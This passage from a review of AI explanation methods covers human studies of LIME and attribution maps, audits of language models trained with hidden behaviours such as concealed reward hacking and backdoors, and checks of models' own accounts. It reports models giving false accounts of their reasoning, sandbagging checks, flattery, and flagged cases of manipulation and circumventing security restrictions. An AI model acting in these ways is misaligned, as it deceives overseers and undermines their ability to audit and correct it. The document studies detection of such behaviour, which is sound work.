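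The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights for five features. Anchors gave a short condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network very probably keeps its answer. Decision-boundary examples showed the edits that turn the input into one that gets the opposite answer. Prototypes showed the most similar known case, and came from a modified network that uses such cases to make its predictions. The fifth kind, a composite, combined the other four.

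In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the network's output and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one.

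Participants never saw explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the network's output, because LIME's explanation practically reveals that output. The network was also wrong on half of the examples. Otherwise, participants could have matched the text network about 81% of the time, its accuracy, just by telling positive reviews from negative ones.

The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 answers. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

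| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
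| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The first two columns of results divide the answers by type of data, and the last two divide the same answers by type of test. Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tables and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would probably produce about one such result even if no explanation helped. But the intervals are so wide that the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points, so it is better evidence against large benefits than against small ones.

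In one failure, the network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" became "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". Only 7 of 13 predictions were right after participants saw explanations. Neither the anchor nor the LIME explanation let a reader work out what this edit would do. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied once that word was gone. LIME gave tiny weights to all three changed words, and nearly all of its predicted score came from the constant term.

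LIME worked better on a review that the network labelled positive. The review said the film "pretty much sucks" but had a funny moment or two. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and the edit kept both words. With LIME or prototypes, 5 of 6 predictions were right, up from 3 of 6.

### Predicting image classifiers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a similar test with 1,150 people, recruited online, but used only attribution maps. Participants studied five images at a time with the network's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. After three such rounds, the researchers computed

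usefulness = (accuracy after studying with explanations) / (accuracy after studying without them)

The first network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, participants who had studied with Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, correctly predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for those who had studied without maps. Several methods also helped, but less, with leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. No method helped with photographs of two fox species that a network often confused.

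Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show which part of an image matters but not which feature of that part. A highlighted patch of snow is enough to reveal the husky network's rule, but a highlighted fox's ear could mean that the network used the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. Consistent with this, the maps were less useful when they highlighted similar-looking regions in the two classes. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only three tasks.

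The usual automatic test of faithfulness, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, did not predict which maps helped people. Some of the methods that scored best on it were among the least useful. An accurate map can still be too hard to learn from, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

One group received maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and were computed without using the network. These participants did slightly worse than those without maps on huskies (a usefulness of 0.95) and foxes (0.94), but slightly better on leaves (1.02). Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such small and inconsistent differences.

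Few studies directly compare these families of explanation on images. In a large 2021 study, Giang Nguyen and colleagues found that attributions helped people no more than the nearest training images did.

### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

The husky network's flaw is easy to notice on a map because everyone can see the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the flaw might be, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class of images. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

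Attribution maps for the defective networks highlighted the tag or the stripes when an image contained them, but the blur was much harder to detect. On images without the tag or the stripes, the maps showed no clear sign of the defect. An attribution can only score what is in the input, so a user who doesn't know about the tag has to come across an image that contains it to discover the problem.

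The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for normal networks that didn't use it. Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. In earlier tests, it had produced almost the same maps for trained and random networks.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible irrelevant cues. The median ratings were:

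| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (attribution) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the defective network. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user chooses, so it can reveal that a network relies on tags only if somebody thinks to test for them.

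Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown, although their ratings are slightly more favourable. Even without a warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the defective network a point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues.

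A surrogate may have an advantage here because it summarises many inputs at once, so the user doesn't have to pick the right one. Jacobs and colleagues found the extra header in their VPN data by following the tree's tests, without having to suspect it first. This worked because each test concerned a single byte that they could look up, whereas a photograph has no list of named parts to consult.

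### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

People can't predict a language model's full answer word for word, so recent experiments instead ask auditors to find a hidden behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the behaviour was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by means the developers didn't intend. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective, so auditors couldn't rely on its answers to direct questions. Three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tool led to success, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer.

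In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start from scratch as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, made-up citations about AI safety and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either sample conversations or documents describing it. They used one of two methods to train each model not to reveal its behaviour.

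The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as successful if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set-up:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
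| Fixed opening words for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools only make the model produce a wider range of text, without explaining anything about the network's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four points.

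Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific laws on AI. For one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a list of active learned features, some of them about AI governance and regulation. Two of the helper-model tools led to 15 successes each.

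In another case, the agent failed to use relevant features. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. The agent received autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool provides good evidence without improving the audit. A more capable agent might make better use of the same features, so the results measure the tool and agent together.

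The training method mattered as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool added more than about two percentage points. Narrow training of this kind can also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so a behaviour that arose gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find than any of the behaviours tested here.

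These results favour careful prompting over interpretability, but that could change as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. He argues that this makes tools that read activations more urgent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned to practical problems. The team now judges its methods by measured results.

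### From finding a cause to correcting it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method, which turns activations into passages of English, on the model with the reward-hacking objective. Agents that could read these passages were better at finding the root cause than agents with the baseline tools. They could also succeed without the training data that had caused the behaviour. Earlier work had relied on that data, which outside auditors rarely have.

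The same method helped researchers find a cause that the developers could correct. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The passages suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language, and these examples confirmed the fault.

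The passages sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the original text doesn't mention, although it is about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens.

Single neurons can also detect harmful text. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for this by their top passages, their automated descriptions and the words they promote, without any labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Somebody who already has such examples is therefore better off training a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

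Changing the activations of chosen neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. The problem is easier than the one in AuditBench because the auditor also has the model from before the training that went wrong.

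They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Someone who tested only the models' answers could have concluded that the correction had worked.

### Explanations that people like but can't use

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's answer. On tables, the composite received an average of 5.1, second only to LIME, although it improved accuracy by just 0.3 points. Across the counterfactual tests, higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct predictions. On text, raising a rating from 4 to 5 corresponded to a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A small link is therefore possible, but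 asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. (The ratings measure approval of the explanation, not people's confidence in their own predictions, which could behave differently.)

Good writing can make the problem worse. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that explanations should be connected stories instead of lists of scores. In their example, a model rates a loan applicant as a good risk, and the SHAP scores are +0.13 for the size of the loan, −0.12 for the applicant's age and smaller amounts for three other features. In the story version, the size of the loan first counts against the applicant, and then the applicant's age pulls the decision back. But SHAP scores are parts of a sum, which has no order, so the sequence of steps was added by whoever wrote the story.

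Cedro and Martens show that standard measures of text quality are inadequate, because text that explains nothing can score as well as a real explanation. Their own measures detect whether a text has the form of a story, but not whether it helps readers predict the model's behavior.

Defenders of these methods can argue that one disappointing experiment proves little, because tasks and users differ. The results do vary by task. The plain gradient was among the least useful maps for huskies and among the best for leaves. In AuditBench, the Petri transcripts raised the number of runs that found a model's habit of deferring to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number that found a bias towards animal welfare from 60 to 37. There is less evidence about users, though Colin and colleagues accept that a novice and an expert may need different explanations. Their participants spent five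 to eight minutes on the task, and an engineer who works with one model for months could presumably learn much more from the same maps.

This reply also limits what a success can prove, since a map that helps people predict the husky network may be useless to a radiologist. A developer should test a map with radiologists before offering it to them. Such tests can be cheap, at least with members of the public. Colin and colleagues estimate that they cost about $50 for each method and task.

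## Which kind of explanation suits which question about a language model?

Addition is convenient for comparing explanations because anyone can check the answer and researchers have studied it in several ways. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One group of learned features gave the rough size of the sum, "near 92". Another gave the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer.

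When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The reply describes the method that schools teach, which appears in many training texts. A model learns to write such explanations by imitating text, but it learns to add as training adjusts its weights, so its explanation doesn't have to match the way it adds.

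### Four explanations of one sum

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers of Llama3-8B, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for nearly all of its arithmetic. One of these neurons is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and makes answers in that range more likely. The researchers matched 91% of the neurons to simple patterns like this, which they call heuristics. No single heuristic determines the answer, but together they usually make the correct number the most likely. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%.

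The descriptions also helped explain mistakes. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

It is still unclear whether models generally add this way. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies find collections of heuristics and others find more orderly, digit-by-digit procedures. Models may differ in how they add. Llama3-8B processes every number up to 1,000 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes single digits might work differently.

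Training examples suit questions about where a model's ability came from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

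The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method rather than the answer. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers. The 5 million documents are only a sample, so a rare document with the exact answer could have been left out. But the sample did contain steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents ranked below the top 500.

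We can work out a feature attribution for 36 + 59 by hand. With a baseline where every digit is 0, the scores are 30 for the 3, 6 for the 6, 50 for the 5 and 9 for the 9. Removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these scores, because the digits don't interact in addition. The scores are correct, but they would be the same for a calculator or a child who carries the 1, so they don't show how the model adds. They also attribute the numerical sum, but a language model outputs probabilities. If we attribute the probability of "95" instead, all four digits get about the same high score, because changing any one of them makes 95 the wrong answer.

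The rule "it adds" is a very short surrogate that predicts the answer to every sum the model gets right, including sums nobody has tried. A decision tree that tests one digit at a time would need 10,000 leaves to do the same for two numbers between 0 and 99, because changing either number by 1 changes the answer.

The rule doesn't cover the model's mistakes or its internal steps, and it doesn't show where else the model adds. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998.

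### The prompt and the training data

Feature attribution is the best choice for finding out which part of a prompt produced an answer. Its simplest form is to remove part of the prompt and run the model again. In one example, Li and colleagues add the words "Hint: B" to a question about the first US president and compare the model's answers with and without the hint. When this method fails, the reason is usually redundancy. Removing the hint changes nothing if the model would have chosen B anyway, or if the prompt contains the hint twice and only one copy is removed.

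Training examples suit the question of where a model learned something, although the cause isn't always a document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later, two thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

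The developers then compared outputs with and without these words for the same training task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned creatures. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, in nearly the same proportion. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples in later training, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins.

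An influence function would probably have pointed to these reused outputs, which are causes of the later habit but also products of the earlier one. It would have missed the reward, which is not a training text. OpenAI's explanation is well supported, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which is to train the model again without the reward.

### Steps inside the model

Neuron descriptions, joined into circuits, are the best way to find out what a model represents and computes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used them to test whether a model solves the same calculation with the same neurons when it appears as a bare sum, as Python code or in a word problem. They found the important neurons in Llama-3-8B separately for each format and kept those shared by all three. Switching these off damaged the model's arithmetic, while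 switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons' activations per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

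The conclusion is plausible, but the 97% makes the test look stronger than it is. Both runs have the same correct answer, and the copied neurons are in the later layers, where a simple classifier can already read that answer from the activations, so copying them may just deliver the finished result. The test shows that these neurons carry the answer, but the failed run could have gone wrong much earlier, for instance when the model picked the numbers out of a story. Explanations of internal parts often have this problem, since they may correctly identify where a result is stored without showing how the model got it.

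### Rules and unfamiliar cases

A surrogate is the natural way to summarise the rule a model follows across a narrow task. It doesn't have to be a tree. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, where it often gets a digit wrong by one. For each column, they define a "carry potential" from the column sums r₁, r₂, … to its right:

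Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right sum to 14 and 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model works with a noisy version of this number:

estimated potential = Φ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

If σ were 0.05, a potential of 1.51 would almost never lead to an error. With a potential of 0.98, the noise would push the estimate past 1 about a third of the time, making the model carry a 1 when it shouldn't. The model's errors do cluster where the potential is near a whole number and are rare in between. Wen and colleagues also read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's activations, and used them to correct many of its wrong digits. "It adds, but its carries are noisy" is therefore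 a much better surrogate than "it adds". Like any surrogate, it may not match the model on inputs unlike those used to test it.

Comparison cases are the most direct way to find out what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, because one can construct the situation and run the model. Naganna and colleagues' results include a simple example. They gave three models the same 2,520 multiplication problems in each format. The two models below differ most in size:

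| Model | Python code | Bare problem | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.3% | 21.0% | 48.2% |

Anyone who tested only code would have greatly overestimated both models. The other two formats rank in a different order for each model, so the larger model's results would have been a poor guide to the smaller one's.

Such tests cover only the situations someone thought of. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses the extreme flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed in 2025. People noticed it in the model's behaviour, and the developers corrected it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals revealed the problem beforehand or helped fix it. Potts would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing to judge a model's risks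 in the near term, but expects such tests to eventually start failing as the stakes rise. Internal evidence could already help testers choose what to test. For example, the noisy-carry model gives a reason to test sums with a potential near a whole number more than random ones.

### Checking a model's own account

A model's stated reason for its answer is a hypothesis about the model, and the other kinds of explanation can test it. The right test depends on what the reason is about. If the reason is a passage in the prompt, one can change that passage and see whether the answer changes. If it is a general policy, such as never recommending a particular medicine, comparison cases will show whether the model's answers follow the policy. If the reason is that the model learned a fact from a particular book, checking it requires the training data.

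Claims about a model's internal steps are the hardest to check from its outputs alone. A model that carries the 1 when adding and a model that doesn't can give the same correct sums, so testing their answers can't tell them apart. Researchers at Anthropic needed an attribution graph to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong.

Researchers used the same method to examine longer written reasoning. In a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model accurately reported computing the square root of 64. In another problem, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. Because the same model can give both true and false accounts of similar work, a few accurate accounts are no reason to trust the next one.

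Training can make these accounts more accurate. Li and colleagues trained models to describe learned features and to predict the results of two kinds of experiment. In the first, they removed part of a prompt to see how the model's answer changed. In the second, they replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. They ran the experiments to get the correct answers for training. For both kinds of experiment, a model trained to explain itself generally predicted the results better than a different model trained to explain it.

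The word "themselves" is slightly loose here, because the explainer is a copy that changes during training while the model it describes stays fixed. But unlike "I carried the 1", the explainer's accounts predict the results of particular experiments, so anyone with access to the model can run some of those experiments and count how many predictions were right.

### Matching questions to explanations

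| Question | Best-suited explanation | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt produced this answer? | Feature attribution | Text interface for removal; weights for the fastest methods | From about two runs to one run per part | Repeated or already known information gets a low score |
| Where did the model learn this? | Training examples | Training data, and usually weights | Ranking all the data for one answer costs about as much as training the model | The cause is a reward, or a document outside the sample |
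| What does it represent and compute inside? | Neuron descriptions, joined into circuits | Weights | 5 to 60 cents to label a graph automatically, or one to two hours by hand | Labels are too broad, or show where a result is stored but not how it arose |
| What rule does it follow across a narrow task? | Surrogate | Text interface | Many runs to build, almost nothing to use | The rule stops matching outside the tested inputs |
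| What will it do in unfamiliar cases? | Comparison cases | Text interface | One or more runs per case, plus the work of inventing it | Nobody thought of the case that matters |
| Is its own stated reason true? | Comparison cases for reasons about the prompt; neuron descriptions for internal steps | Text interface, or weights | A few runs, or hours of tracing | A false reason fits all the answers |

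The labelling costs come from Patel and colleagues and don't include testing the labels. The estimate for ranking training data comes from Ruis and colleagues, who needed much less themselves because they used a sample and handled about 80 questions at once.

A person with only a text interface can begin to answer four of the six questions. For the most part, only developers can investigate the questions about training and internal steps, though outside researchers can too if the model's weights or data are published.

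### Combining explanations

Suppose a model answers a question about a long contract, and somebody wants to know how the contract led to the answer. Removing clauses one at a time until the answer changes, then tracing only the connections from that clause, is quicker than tracing the influence of every clause through the network. The last step is to switch off the neurons along that route. If the answer changes in the same way as it did without the clause, the two results support each other. If it doesn't, the information probably also reaches the answer by another route.

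Naganna and colleagues similarly combined a method that takes little compute with an exact one to search for arithmetic neurons. They first estimated every neuron's effect with a gradient, much as researchers do for an attribution graph, and kept the 2,000 neurons with the highest estimates in each layer, about a seventh of the layer in Llama-3-8B. They then replaced the activation of each of these neurons with its activation on a different problem, measured the actual effect and kept the top 200.

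The exact second step can't recover anything the estimate has discarded. In the network that computes "at least one input is on", both inputs have a gradient of 0 when both are on, so a shortlist based on gradients would drop them both, although together they determine the output. Neurons that can substitute for each other could be dropped for the same reason.

Agreement between methods is most convincing when they can't make the same mistake. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried attribution graphs, features from sparse autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Attribution graphs are often built from learned features too, so the graphs and the sparse autoencoders could miss the same concept. Removing a sentence from the prompt doesn't depend on learned features, so it is a better check on either of these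 two methods.

### Long runs by agents

A model that works as an agent may take hundreds of steps, using tools and reacting to the results. People then ask about the whole run, such as which early decision led to a failure, why the agent never checked its work, or how several agents came to act together. None of the kinds of explanation in the table answers these questions well.

Most attributions and circuits explain one output at a time. If an agent writes 200 messages of 300 tokens each, explaining every token would take 60,000 graphs. At 5 cents each, labelling them would cost $3,000, and someone would still have to connect them. Researchers have traced statements back through up to 17 steps of a conversation, but an agent's earlier actions also change the files and web pages that it reads later. An omission, such as failing to run a check, is even harder to explain because there is no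 output to start from.

Comparison cases need complete new runs, and two runs from the same starting point can differ by chance. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of its runs, and someone suspects deleting one line of its instructions would halve that rate. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 200 runs with the line and 200 without it. A surrogate would need a fixed list of inputs, which a changing environment doesn't have. Training examples have the same limitation as in the goblin case, since developers often train agents with rewards for whole runs.

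In practice, people read the records of the runs and use other models to help choose which ones to read. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes one such check from Anthropic's system card for that model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 records of tests for dangerous abilities, checking for signs that Opus 4.6 was refusing or deliberately doing badly, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious cases. The check found no explicit case of Opus 4.6 hiding its abilities.

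Internal features can help people choose which training records to read. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a program flagged records in which the activity of certain features was in the top 1%. These included cases of manipulation and of the model getting around security restrictions. People still had to read the flagged records to work out what had happened.
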